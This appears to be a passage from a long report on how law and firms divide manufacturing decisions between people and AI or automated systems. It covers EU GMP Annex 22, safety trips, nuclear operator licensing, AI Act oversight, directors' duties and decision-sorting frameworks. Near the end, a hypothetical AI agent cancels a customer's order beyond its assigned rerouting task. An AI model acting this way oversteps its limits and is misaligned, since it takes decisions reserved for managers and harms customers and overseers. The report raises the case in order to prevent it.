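The company that holds the marketing authorisation is ultimately responsible for the medicine, while the Qualified Person is responsible for the individual batch. Article 52 of the EU directive requires member states to enforce the Qualified Person's duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. Member states may allow a Qualified Person to be suspended as soon as proceedings begin over an alleged failure in those duties.

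This arrangement closes much of the responsibility gap that worries philosophers, because everyone knows in advance who will answer for the batch. It could also make the Qualified Person a scapegoat for faults in a quality system she did not design. The directive reduces that danger by requiring the manufacturer to give her the facilities she needs. The manufacturer must also tell the authorities immediately if it replaces her unexpectedly, which makes it harder to remove her just after she has refused to certify a batch.

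The EU is replacing the directive as part of a wider reform of its medicines law, which evidently keeps the post of Qualified Person. ECA Academy's *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* reports that the new text moves the qualifications for the post into an annex without making them much easier to meet. The academy's news list dates the final approval to 2 December 2026. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*, a transition period will last until 2028.

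### AI in the medicine factory

Regulators have also drafted rules for the AI that firms use in reaching such decisions. PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, drafted *Annex 22* with inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The draft, published for consultation in July 2025, would add six pages on AI to the guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). It covers models that learned from data and that manufacturers use in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

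A model for critical use would have to be static, meaning that it does not go on learning while the factory uses it, and deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. A camera that has learned to recognise cracked tablets would qualify if its engineers froze the network after training. Hybrid intelligence in the strict sense would not qualify, because the camera would learn from each correction the inspectors made. The factory could still collect the corrections, train a new version separately and put it through the tests before using it.

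Those tests require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the factory has to know how often its present inspectors are wrong. The model's developers must never have had access to the test data. The system should record which features of an image led to a rejection, so a reviewer can see whether the network reacted to a crack or to a reflection beside it. If the model's confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider letting it return "undecided" instead of a guess.

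A firm may test a model less thoroughly if the model only gives input to a human operator's decision. It must then monitor the operator's training and performance as it would for any manual task, and for a critical process it may have to check every output. Drapeau (2026) writes in the trade-press article *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that less assurance about the model requires more assurance about the person. This trade-off is reasonable only if operators notice the model's errors.

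The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses. For other uses, such as summarising training material, a person who is qualified in the ordinary sense must be responsible for checking that the output is suitable. The draft presents the exclusion as a consequence of its two conditions on models, but the exclusion goes further. A manufacturer could download a language model, freeze it and remove the random choice of words. With careful engineering, the model would give the same output each time, but the draft would still exclude it by name.

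Drapeau gives better reasons for caution. A manufacturer cannot show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. A language model's explanation of an answer may not describe how the model reached it, and the model can assign a high probability to a false sentence. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier may change it without the manufacturer noticing. Downloading and freezing the model solves only this last problem.

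Even so, Drapeau does not think variable output should rule a system out. People also give different answers on different days, and the industry has learned to manage them through training, procedures and supervision. That is a fair point, but inspectors have had generations to learn how tired or careless people fail and far less time to learn how language models fail.

The exclusion may be dropped. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents to the consultation wanted rules based on risk and intended use, with no categorical ban on any technology. In the summer of 2026 EMA held a two-day workshop on generative AI in medicine manufacturing. EMA's announcement of the workshop, *Good manufacturing practice*, includes the questions of what level of human oversight is still necessary when a firm installs guardrails (technical limits on what a model can do), and whether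 there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

Drapeau found no final version of Annex 22 as of 11 August 2026, and wrote that EMA's inspectors planned to send one to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a software vendor's guide updated on 19 October, still treated the text as a consultation draft. Manufacturers can therefore treat the draft as a good indication of what inspectors will expect, but not as a rule in force.

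*Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to a small maker of homeopathic products in Michigan. The owner had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records. When investigators pointed out that she had never validated her manufacturing process, she replied that the agent had not told her the law required this. The FDA told her that if she resumed production, an authorised human in the firm's quality unit would have to review and clear anything an AI agent produced for this work.

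The investigators also found insects and filth in the building, so better software alone would not have made the firm compliant. But the letter applies rules written long before AI agents, and these were enough to place the responsibility on the owner. US law requires approval from a quality unit that the firm appoints, whereas EU law requires it from an individual with prescribed qualifications.

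### Machines that must not wait

Unlike a batch of tablets, which can wait in quarantine for a week, a tank whose pressure is rising may burst within minutes. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, describes how to protect a plant automatically. A sensor measures the pressure, a small dedicated computer compares it with a limit, and a valve closes or opens if the pressure is too high. Engineers call this a trip. The operator does not have to approve it and will often learn of it from an alarm afterwards.

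Regulators such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive treat the standard as good practice, although it is not a statute, so a plant that ignores it will have to show that its own method is as safe. The standard has no general rule that machines must make such decisions, but a firm has to calculate how much protection it needs, and the result often rules out leaving the decision to a person.

Suppose the pressure in a tank would rise dangerously once in ten years, and the firm will tolerate a burst no more than once in 10,000 years. The protection has to reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. Engineers usually assume that an operator with a clear alarm and enough time will fail to respond correctly about one time in ten, which reduces the risk by a factor of ten. The plant still needs protection that fails no more than once in 100 times. An independent automatic trip can provide that, but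 a second alarm for the same operator cannot. If there are only two minutes to act, the firm can hardly count on the operator, and the trip has to provide the whole reduction.

US regulations include general design criteria for water-cooled nuclear power reactors, which require a protection system that automatically starts the systems needed to keep the fuel within its limits, including those that shut down the nuclear reaction. A utility cannot comply by relying on an operator to start them instead.

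The machines in these rules are usually much simpler than the camera at the reject gate. A trip may depend only on whether one measurement passes a set limit, and engineers can test it by raising the signal and checking that the valve moves. IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at the top three of its four safety levels. Rules that allow a machine to shut down a chemical plant are therefore poor evidence that the law would allow a neural network to run one.

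### Why starting again is different

IEC 61511 normally requires the plant to stay in its safe state after a trip until someone resets the safety system. It also normally requires a manual way to trigger the shutdown that does not depend on the safety computer. Either the person or the machine can stop the plant, but the machine should not restart it merely because the pressure has fallen.

EU machinery law follows the same pattern. Most machines must have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. Once someone presses the button, the stop command must remain in force until someone deliberately releases it. Releasing the button must only permit a restart, not cause one. The machine may then start only through "voluntary actuation of a control device". As an exception, machines in automatic mode may restart without intervention if this creates no hazard. For example, a packaging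 machine behind a locked fence could resume when more boxes arrive.

These rules also affect the case of the press with the faulty guard switch. Machinery law requires manufacturers to design movable safety guards so that a component failure prevents the machine from starting or stops its dangerous movements. A properly designed press would have detected the fault and stopped, whatever the shift leader thought about the dialysis patients. The manufacturer would have made that choice years earlier because the law required it.

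One reason to treat stopping and restarting differently is the harm a mistake can do. An unnecessary stop at the press loses an hour's production, while an unwanted restart can crush the hand of a mechanic who has reached in to clear a jam. Another reason is that the decisions need different information. The stop depends on a fact that engineers chose in advance, such as an open guard. Before restarting, someone has to find out why the machine stopped, whether the cause has gone, and whether anybody is still inside. The sensors may not cover every place where a person could be.

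The effects of inattention also vary, as with the shaking press whose operator was away. The rules let a machine act on its own when a person's failure to respond would be dangerous, and otherwise have it wait for a person.

Stopping is not always safe, although this reasoning assumes it is. A nuclear reactor still produces heat after shutdown and needs cooling, and some chemical mixtures overheat if the stirrer stops. Engineers must therefore define the safe state for each process, which may involve keeping a pump running. Needless trips are also risky, because every trip leads to another start-up, when temperatures and pressures are changing and operators are busiest. If a trip goes off too often, people will also be tempted to disable it.

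### Licensed people at a reactor

Nuclear law reserves more than a reactor's restart for people. Under US regulations, only licensed operators, and trainees and others under their direction, may manipulate a reactor's controls, meaning the devices that directly affect the nuclear reaction or the reactor's power. A licensed operator must be present at the controls at all times while the reactor runs. Operators must pass examinations and meet medical standards to get a licence, and then keep up their training. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can take the licence away.

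The automatic protection system can shut the reactor down even if the operator objects. An engineering standard that the NRC has made part of its regulations then requires deliberate action by an operator to return the safety systems to normal. The rules thus require a machine to make the first decision and a person to make the second, sometimes within the same hour.

A further rule lets a plant depart from the conditions of its own licence in an emergency if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no permitted action would obviously do as well. This decision is much harder, and a licensed senior operator must at least approve it. The people who wrote the plant's rules knew that they could not foresee everything, as McDowell thought about moral codes, so they specified who may break the rules, without claiming that only a human could find the right answer.

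Reactors that need little human help have created pressure to change this system. In October 2024 the NRC proposed Part 53, a new set of regulations for advanced reactors. For plants whose safety does not depend on an operator's response to an accident, the proposal introduced "generally licensed" operators. The company would train and examine them under an approved programme, and they would not need individual licences from the NRC. The proposal would also allow reactors to adjust their output automatically to demand, as long as a person or an automatic system could reject a demand that threatened safety.

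The proposal kept the operator but reduced what the state must know about her as her mistakes became less consequential. This fits a law concerned with competence. If the law were based on a belief that machines should never decide about nuclear power, better engineering would not have been a reason to relax it.

### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The rules described so far concern particular products or plants. The EU AI Act applies across industries and regulates AI systems by their risk. Its Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

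- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Article 26 also requires the firm that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

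None of this requires the overseer to make each decision. A person on the loop, who watches the system and can intervene, may satisfy Article 14 even if she lets a thousand outputs take effect in a day. The same article requires more for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum work. The article has no such requirement for personnel software or factory equipment.

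A firm that thinks Article 14 requires a person to decide every case might exhaust an employee by having her approve every output of a system that needs only supervision. Another firm might add a stop button to software that dismisses employees and assume that this is enough, although Article 22 of the GDPR still restricts decisions that software makes alone. Article 14 also doesn't guarantee that the overseer will use her powers well, since she may be able to override a system but not notice when she should.

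High-risk systems fall into two main groups. The first consists of uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruiting and dismissing people, evaluating their performance, and assigning tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. This group includes the software that ranks the pump-housing plant's staff by output, but might not include the program that fills the night shift if it considers only who is available and qualified. Annex III also covers AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

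The second group is AI that is itself a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, clarified what a safety component is. The term excludes AI that a firm uses solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as automation, efficiency or quality control, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A camera that sorts housings for garden fountains is plainly not a safety component, while one that stops the press when it detects a hand under the blade is. A sorting camera is harder to classify when the housings are for dialysis machines, because a crack that it misses could eventually hurt a patient.

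The hand-detecting camera also shows why the Act uses the words "appropriate and proportionate" about human oversight. It would be foolish to give the worker a button that cancels the camera's stop while the blade is falling. Under sensible oversight, the camera can stop the press without anyone's agreement, and someone can notice when the camera has stopped working and switch the press off.

### Later dates and a separate route for machinery

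Article 14 does not yet bind these systems. High-risk obligations were generally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them shortly before that date. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I. The obligations will largely not apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date until someone changes their design significantly. A plant that buys its ranking software in 2026 could therefore use it for years without the kind of overseer Article 14 describes, though data protection and employment law already apply to it.

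The Omnibus treats machinery differently. In May, Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, described the Omnibus as an attempt to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, that month's provisional agreement reportedly moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the final text kept the main compromises of May and also amended the Machinery Regulation.

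Only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly to products in Section B, and Article 14 is not among them, so requirements for human oversight of AI in these products have to come from the law on the product. After the move, a manufacturer of presses would find the rules on its hand-detecting camera in machinery law, while the personnel department of the same plant would find the rules on its ranking in the AI Act.

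The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, well before the postponed parts of the AI Act. It keeps the rules on emergency stops and deliberate restarts, and adds requirements for machines whose behaviour changes as they learn or that work with some autonomy. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and permitted space for movement, and it must be possible to correct it at all times to keep it safe. It must also record data on its safety-related decisions, which helps explain why a robot arm, for example, moved when it did.

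If machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, an outside body must assess the machine before sale, and the manufacturer cannot declare it safe on its own. Under this wording, a manufacturer might argue that the hand-detecting camera needs no outside assessment, because its network evolved during training but no longer changes once the press is in use. The draft Annex 22, by contrast, treats freezing a network in this way as only the first of many conditions.

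Under the Regulation, people therefore make most of their judgements before the machine goes into service. Designers define the task, assessors examine the evidence, and the machine then acts within the limits they have set. The worker still controls the emergency stop and the restart, but she is not asked to approve each movement of the arm, which works too fast for that.

### Directors and their advisers

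Company law gives directors the decisions that concern the whole company, such as whether to close the pump-housing plant, and several countries require some or all directors to be human. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, every member of the board must be a natural person. Germany requires the same of the members of a stock corporation's management board, who must also have full legal capacity. The United Kingdom allows one company to be a director of another, but every company must have at least one director who is a natural person.

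These rules are older than any software that could plausibly serve as a director. They ensure there is someone whom shareholders can sue, courts can disqualify and, in serious cases, prosecutors can charge. They still let directors delegate some decisions. A board may let a program order sand for the moulds or set the price of a spare part, just as it leaves such matters to employees.

A board resolution to carry out whatever a program recommended, such as closing a plant, would be hard to reconcile with company law in Germany or the United Kingdom. German law requires the management board to run the company "under its own responsibility", and lawyers generally take this to mean that it cannot hand over central leadership decisions. In the United Kingdom, directors have a statutory duty to exercise independent judgement. The standard articles for private companies let directors delegate their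 powers to "such person or committee" as they think fit, but software is not a person or a committee.

The directors may still take advice from the program. Suppose it forecasts that demand for the housings will fall by a third and recommends closure. Under Germany's business judgement rule, directors do not breach their duty if they could reasonably assume that they were acting on adequate information and for the good of the company, even if the decision turns out badly. The rule does not exclude information from a machine, but the directors would need to know roughly what the forecast is based on and whether it includes the hospital contract that the sales manager signed last week.

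In 2011, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set conditions for company directors who rely on an expert's legal advice. The directors must give an independent and qualified expert a full account of the facts, then check carefully whether the answer is plausible. Courts may come to apply similar conditions to AI, though the comparison is imperfect because a lawyer can ask for a missing document and can be liable for bad advice, while a forecasting program may work without the document and produce a figure with no sign of uncertainty.

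Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from "any other person" whom the company selected with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe to be competent in the matter. A program is not a person, so a director who asks a chatbot for a forecast on her own may not have this protection. She is in a better position if the finance director tests the forecast, explains its weaknesses and presents it as his own report.

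The duty to be informed could also work against directors who avoid AI. If forecasting programs become clearly better than the sales department's estimates, and competitors routinely use them, a board that closes a profitable plant without consulting one may struggle to convince a court that it was adequately informed.

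## How firms sort standardised decisions from those needing judgement

Laws require a person to decide on a dismissal or the release of a medicine, but they leave most of a plant's decisions to the firm. No statute determines which machine casts the next order of pump housings, and there may be none on whether the ventilator maker or the fountain maker gets the last batch. Managers usually start sorting these decisions by separating the routine ones from the rest, a distinction much older than industrial AI.

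### Programmed and non-programmed decisions

Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of AI research, distinguished programmed from non-programmed decisions in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). A programmed decision, such as reordering office supplies, comes up repeatedly, and the organisation has a definite procedure for it. A non-programmed decision is new, has a structure that is hard to make out, or is important enough to deserve individual treatment. Simon saw the two as ends of a continuous scale.

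A clerk following a manual makes what Simon called programmed decisions, and he expected computers to help with non-programmed ones too, by searching for solutions with rules of thumb as people do. His distinction therefore does not divide work between people and machines, and a firm that treats non-programmed decisions as only for people needs a further argument. Simon's definition also mixes how clear a decision is with how important it is. For example, stopping a press when its guard opens is very important but requires no deliberation.

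It helps to ask first whether a decision is standardised, before considering how important it is. A standardised decision recurs, and its aim, the relevant facts and the acceptable answers are settled in advance. For the housing with a pore in its flange, the aim is settled because the customer has specified how wide a pore may be, and the facts are known because a camera can measure it. Competent inspectors mostly agree about which housings to reject, and feedback is frequent because a pressure test soon exposes a bad one.

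The dismissal meets none of the criteria for a standardised decision. The aim might be to cut costs, to keep the best workers or to be fair to those who have served longest. The relevant facts include three weeks of training that the software did not count. Two experienced managers could read the same file and disagree. The firm will also never find out how the man would have worked if he had stayed.

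A firm can test for agreement by having three experienced people judge the same thirty old cases separately. If they differ on ten of them, either the decision needs judgement or the rule is badly written and the firm should improve it first. Agreement alone is not enough, since three inspectors who learned from the same foreman may share his mistakes. A firm that never sees the results of a decision would not notice such mistakes, so standardising that decision is risky even if everyone agrees.

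### What experts expected by 2030

Piller, Nitsch and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Next Generation Manufacturing*, asked 35 experts from eight countries, 23 in industry and 12 at universities, how production would change by 2030. The researchers, mainly from RWTH Aachen University, used an online Delphi survey, in which participants see each other's anonymous estimates and reasons and can then revise their own. The survey covered 24 predictions, and about 30 experts answered the two that matter most for sorting decisions.

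On average, they gave a 65 per cent probability to the prediction that people and AI would make strategic production decisions in close interaction. They gave 50 per cent to the prediction that operative production decisions would "no longer lie with people" because AI agents would make them. The second prediction is harder to fulfil, which may explain its lower probability. It comes true only if people stop making operative decisions, whereas managers who consult software about a new production line would fulfil the first.

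Piller and colleagues counted a prediction as agreed if the middle half of the estimates spanned no more than 20 percentage points. The span was 30 points for strategic decisions and 35 for operative ones, so the panel agreed on neither. Only four of the survey's 24 predictions met this standard. The book's chapter on work organisation calls joint strategic decision making "very likely to occur" but also reports that the experts took no clear position on it. The eight or nine experts from outside Germany did agree among themselves about it, but such a small group is weak evidence of wider opinion.

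In their written comments, which give a clearer picture than the averages, most of the experts expected people to keep the authority to decide, with AI helping them decide faster. They thought the most probable scenario was that software would handle supporting processes, while people would still handle outliers and make crucial, safety-critical decisions. The book describes research on one tool for machining, where the algorithm makes the final decision, and another for planning the manufacture of parts from fibre-reinforced composites, where the algorithm makes suggestions and a person decides.

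Whether a decision is safety-critical is a poor test of whether a person should make it. When the pressure in a tank is rising, for example, the decision is safety-critical, but engineers automate it because a person would be too slow or too unreliable. Leaving safety-critical decisions to people makes sense only if they have time to think. Outliers raise a different problem, because someone must first notice that a case is unusual. If the software does this, people will see only the outliers it recognises.

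The experts made these forecasts before ChatGPT existed. Counts of AI users do not show whether people or machines make the decisions today. According to Bisoi (2025) in *Ethical AI*, 78 per cent of organisations worldwide use AI in at least one business function, but a firm counts as a user whether its software suggests a repair or books the mechanic. Studies inside plants and firms' own rules are better evidence of who decides.

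### Bosch's three modes

Bosch, a German engineering group with roughly 400,000 employees, published a code of ethics for AI in February 2020. The company will not allow AI to weigh the lives of individuals or groups against each other, a limit it calls a "red line" (Bosch, 2020). Another principle is that AI should not decide about people without a human *Kontrollinstanz*, a person or body that checks the decisions.

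Bosch's *In brief*, the English translation of the code, changes the rule by requiring a "human arbiter" for AI decisions that "affect people". A production schedule affects people without being a decision about any of them. An arbiter also normally has the last word, whereas a checker may only look at the result later. The company's press release, Bosch's *AI code of ethics*, goes further and makes humans the ultimate arbiter of *any* AI-based decision. An engineer who wanted to know whether the planning program needs somebody's approval could get different answers from the original, the translation and the press release.

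The code describes three modes, and the press release gives an example of each:

- *Human-in-command*: the AI is purely a tool, for example one that helps people to classify objects.
- *Human-in-the-loop*: the AI decides, but a person can override it at any time, as a driver can with a parking assistant.
- *Human-on-the-loop*: engineers set the parameters during development, and the AI then decides each case. An emergency brake works like this and leaves the driver no scope to intervene.

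Bosch uses two of these terms differently from most guidance for firms. It says its parking assistant, which acts unless the driver objects, has a human *in* the loop, while others would say *on* the loop. It uses *on* the loop for its emergency brake, which others would call full delegation with a check afterwards. If a supplier and a customer sign a contract for "a human in the loop", one could therefore expect the machine to act when the operator does nothing, while the other expects it to wait. It would be safer for the contract to specify what happens if nobody responds.

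The check after a decision is also ambiguous. The code promises a human review to people affected by a decision, while the press release says engineers test whether the system stayed within its parameters. A brake can stay within its parameters and still hurt someone because the parameters were wrong. Only a review that starts from the injured person's complaint is likely to find that error.

Even with the red line, engineers face a hard choice about how certain the system must be that a pedestrian is ahead before it brakes. If it brakes too readily, more drivers will be hit from behind, and if it waits too long, more pedestrians will be hit. The people who set this parameter have to weigh the risks to the two groups against each other, which the AI never does.

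Bosch's code for its AI products contains no test for choosing between the modes. Its examples suggest that the time available matters most. Someone classifying objects can wait, a driver who is parking has a few seconds, and an emergency leaves no time. Bisoi applies the same modes to factories. His example of a human in command is a worker who reviews the software's grading of raw materials, and his example of a human in the loop is a technician who reviews its maintenance advice. In both cases the software makes a suggestion and a person decides, so the labels do little to distinguish them.

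### Who does the sorting

Whether a decision looks standardised can depend on whom you ask. Vegter, Blok and Wesselink, in *Process industry disrupted*, studied a chemical plant that was about to get a data analysis tool and a pharmaceutical plant that had recently introduced one. They worked between 2019 and 2021, mostly by video because of the pandemic, and operators carried a tablet around the site to show them the work. Management at four of the six companies they approached found the project too academic or too exploratory.

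A university researcher had built a model of the chemical plant's production process from past data. He wanted people with different jobs to discuss it, but only managers, a senior technologist and academics came to the meeting. The plant's staff explained that it was harder to arrange a video call with operators. The plant manager did not want to give operators the tool yet. He said that if the staff had deliberately raised the temperature and accepted some loss of efficiency, they did not want a notification from the tool about it every half hour.

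One engineer there thought that operators at the control panel "shouldn't change anything" unless something stopped or looked abnormal. An engineer had also proposed automating a list of about twenty checks that a panel operator had written out, but dropped the idea because people were so attached to the list, which he found funny. But Vegter and colleagues saw operators combine their instrument readings with what they knew about particular pieces of equipment. At the pharmaceutical plant, an operator thinking aloud inferred possible contamination from oxygen and acidity readings. Contamination would be a reason to depart from the usual steps.

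The engineers thus considered the decision standardised, while the operators thought it needed judgement. Engineers who sort a plant's decisions alone will probably classify too many as standardised, because they know the written procedure better than the exceptions. But operators have a stake in the result, since their jobs may depend on it. It seems best for both groups to review real cases together, including some where the operator was right to depart from the procedure.

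At the pharmaceutical plant, by contrast, most operators made decisions without the AI tool meant to support them. The tool once alerted a senior operator to falling pH, a measure of acidity, before the ordinary monitor showed anything, and he fixed the fault quickly. But it needed its own screen and sent its alarms by email, and everyone but him stopped logging in. Before building a model, the staff now ask operators which problems are hard to spot. The study covered two plants and little more than a dozen interviews, so it cannot show how common any of this is.

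Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, examines similar disagreements about predictive maintenance, in which software uses sensor data to warn of faults before a machine breaks down. One of his two cases is a pump manufacturer that monitors the pumps it has sold. Some interviewees assumed that nearly every warning would be correct. If so, the software could propose a repair, schedule it, assign staff and order parts, while a supervisor approved each step. Herrmann expects that supervisor to find the work monotonous and to trust the system too much. The operators doubted that someone responsible for a series of workstations would know enough about any one of them.

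The pump manufacturer's data analysts assumed that many warnings could be false. Under their plan, people check a warning against the data and, if necessary, at the pump, then decide whether to repair the pump, prepare a repair or do nothing. They decide separately whether the software needs changing. Both plans involve a person, but the supervisor who approves each step in the other plan makes only a standardised decision. Under the analysts' plan, people still judge whether there is a fault at all.

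A firm must also decide who may change the software's settings. Middle managers in Herrmann's other case worried that workers would adjust the warnings to reduce their own maintenance work, so they wanted to reserve changes for a few "key users". The people he interviewed objected that these key users would be overloaded and too far from the equipment. Alternatively, operators could try out a change, and a team including their foreman would compare it with past cases before making it permanent. This seems to address both worries, though Herrmann collected options that people discussed and did not measure which worked best.

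The pump manufacturer sorts decisions continuously. When machine learning flags an unfamiliar deviation, service technicians and data analysts look for the cause together. Once they understand it, they add an explicit rule to the ordinary monitoring software, which can then display the reason for the alarm. In Simon's terms, the team turns a non-programmed decision into a programmed one. A programmed decision can also become non-programmed again. If the plant starts casting its housings in a new alloy, the inspectors may no longer agree about which pores matter, and rejecting a housing will need judgement until they agree again.

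### Five questions

In the conceptual paper *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, Jadad (2026) advises managers to locate a specific decision or task on that spectrum instead of the whole organisation. "Scheduling", for example, is too broad to sort, because moving an order to another machine and moving a worker to the night shift are different decisions even if one program makes both.

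None of these sources contains a complete sorting procedure. The five questions below combine ideas from them with the laws on reserved decisions, and this approach is untested.

1. *Does a law settle who decides?* If it requires a person, a person decides. If it requires an automatic response, the machine acts. An agreement with the works council or a customer may also bind the firm.
2. *Could the decision injure someone or cost someone a livelihood?* A person should take any decision that may cost a worker her job, after listening to her. Where safety is at stake, a machine may bring the process to a safe state alone, but only a person may accept a higher risk.
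3. *Are the aim, the relevant facts and the acceptable answers settled?* If not, a person decides and the software only prepares the decision.
4. *Can the firm reverse the decision before it does harm?* If so, the machine can act and a person can correct it. If not, a person should approve it first, unless a mistake would cost very little.
5. *Is there time for a person to decide?* If not, people must choose the response in advance and make the less harmful one the default.

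The answers can conflict, so their order matters. A law that requires an engineer's signature still applies when the decision is trivial and the machine is better at it. A shortage of time also doesn't settle which aim should come first. If nobody will be available at night to weigh the risk to a worker's hand against patients' need for dialysis, the managers have to do so during the day and write down their decision, and the press should stop until they have.

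Jadad would leave more of some decisions to machines. One end of his scale holds decisions where human involvement would make the outcome worse, such as how to respond to a cyberattack that unfolds faster than people can act. This is convincing for a cyberattack, because everyone at the firm wants the same outcome and can tell whether they got it. It is much less convincing for dismissing an employee, because people disagree about what a good outcome is, and they would have to agree on that before anyone could show that a manager makes the outcome worse.

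### Ten decisions in one plant

The table applies the questions to the imaginary pump-housing plant, on the assumption that it is in Germany.

| Decision | Does a law settle who decides? | Safety or livelihood at stake? | Settled? | Reversible? | Time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute an order to another machine | No | No | Yes | Yes | Hours | System; a planner can change it |
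| Reorder sand for the moulds | No | No | Yes | Usually | Days | System, within a budget |
| Reject a housing for a garden fountain | No | No | Yes | No, but cheap | Seconds | System |
| Stop the press when the guard opens | Yes, an automatic stop | Safety | Yes | Yes | Under a second | System |
| Restart the press after a fault | Usually a person | Safety | No | No | Minutes or more | Someone who has checked the press |
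| Postpone a repair that the software recommends | Sometimes | Possibly safety | Partly | Until the part fails | Days | Technician, using the prediction |
| Fill a night shift | No, but the works council has a say | Health and family life | Partly | Until the shift starts | Hours | Shift leader, from a draft |
| Divide scarce housings between customers | Rarely | Patients' safety | No | Not after delivery | Days | Manager who has asked both customers |
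| Dismiss a worker | In effect, a person | Livelihood | No | With difficulty | Weeks | Manager, after hearing the worker |
| Close the site | The directors | Many livelihoods | No | Hardly ever | Months | Board, using forecasts |

A small change in the facts can mean that a different row's answer applies to a decision. If the housing is for a dialysis machine, a missed crack could hurt a patient. The gate may still reject housings on its own, since rejection is the safe choice, but a person should decide whether to release a doubtful one. A repair to a loading-bay light can be postponed if the software advises it, but a repair to the switch on the press guard should be done immediately.

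The entry for assigning night shifts is the least certain. A worker who can easily swap a shift loses little if the program assigns it, so the plant might let the roster take effect and have the shift leader handle complaints. That would be a mistake if the workers most likely to have a good reason to refuse, such as newcomers on short contracts, were also the least likely to complain.

Jadad gives a chief executive's decision to close a plant as an example of one that should be made without AI, because people should see a human being take responsibility for it. This is a good reason for the chief executive to face the workers herself and to be able to explain the closure without citing an AI's output as the reason. It is a weaker reason to ignore an AI forecast before deciding, particularly as directors are expected under company law to inform themselves.

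### Where the sorting fails

People can sort only the decisions they have listed, and one that looks routine may contain a moral choice. Suppose the planning program is set to minimise overtime and complaints. It will learn to give the unpopular nights to workers who never complain. The shift leader can defend each roster, but by December four of the plant's forty workers have done half of those nights. Nobody chose this uneven split, which resulted from the decision to minimise complaints. Whoever made that decision may not have thought of it as one about fairness.

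The weight assigned to an injury can hide even more. In the example of the press with the faulty guard switch, the control software gives a hand injury a weight of 900 and a late delivery a weight of 40. The software would keep the press running, even though an engineer might well think it cautious to weight an injury more than twenty times as heavily as a late delivery. The risk of an injury that night is about three in a thousand, so the software scores running the press at 0.003 × 900, or 2.7, and stopping it at 40. It would make the same choice for any injury weight below about 13,300. A properly designed press would stop anyway because machinery law requires it, but the same arithmetic could decide how long to postpone a repair or how fast to run a line.

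A firm can reduce this danger by listing every weight, target and limit as a separate decision and asking the same questions about each. The weight for an injury concerns safety and has no agreed value, so a named person should set it after seeing what the software would do with it in a few realistic cases. That person also needs to recognise the choice as a moral one. Bozzelli, Lutters and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in manufacturing*, surveyed 45 people at the first meeting of a working group on the subject in Paris in February 2024. Only a quarter had received any training on ethics in manufacturing, and people who attend such a meeting are presumably more interested in ethics than most of their colleagues.

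Many small decisions can also add up to a large one. Rerouting one order to a sister plant is a standardised decision that a planner can reverse within hours. But if the program moves 1 per cent of the remaining work away each week, the plant will have lost about 41 per cent of its work after a year. The board may then find that closing the half-empty site is the only reasonable choice. It will decide formally and in good faith, but hundreds of reroutings that nobody considered together will have largely determined the outcome. Jadad warns of this kind of drift, in which people keep the titles, committees and signatures while the influence moves elsewhere.

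The chemical plant that Vegter and colleagues visited is a milder real example. The manager said nobody was losing a job to new technology, but he no longer needed to hire as many people. Each shift therefore had fewer operators with more to look after, and there was a fear of being responsible for the whole plant with only three workers. How many people a plant needs to be safe is a serious question, and a firm that only ever decides whether to fill the next vacancy can settle it without considering it. To prevent this, someone has to add up the small decisions regularly and take the total to whoever would have had to approve it as a single change.

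This division assumes that a system makes only the decisions the firm has given it. A program that can only open a gate will stay within its task, but an AI agent with access to several of the firm's systems might not. Suppose an agent assigned to reroute orders finds that it cannot meet one customer's deadline, and cancels another customer's order to free a machine. The table would have reserved that decision for a manager, but the agent had the access needed to make it. To enforce the division, the firm has to build it into the access rights, so that the rerouting agent cannot cancel orders.

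## Referring individual cases to a person: thresholds and costs

Rejecting pump housings is a standardised decision, but some housings are still hard to judge. A dark spot in a photograph may be a pore or a drop of oil. In such cases, the gate can push the part into a side tray for an inspector to examine under a lamp. This is a referral, the passing of an individual case from the system to a person. The plant needs a rule for when to refer, because the camera saves no work if the inspector checks every part, but she can correct its mistakes only on the parts she sees.

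### Chow's rule

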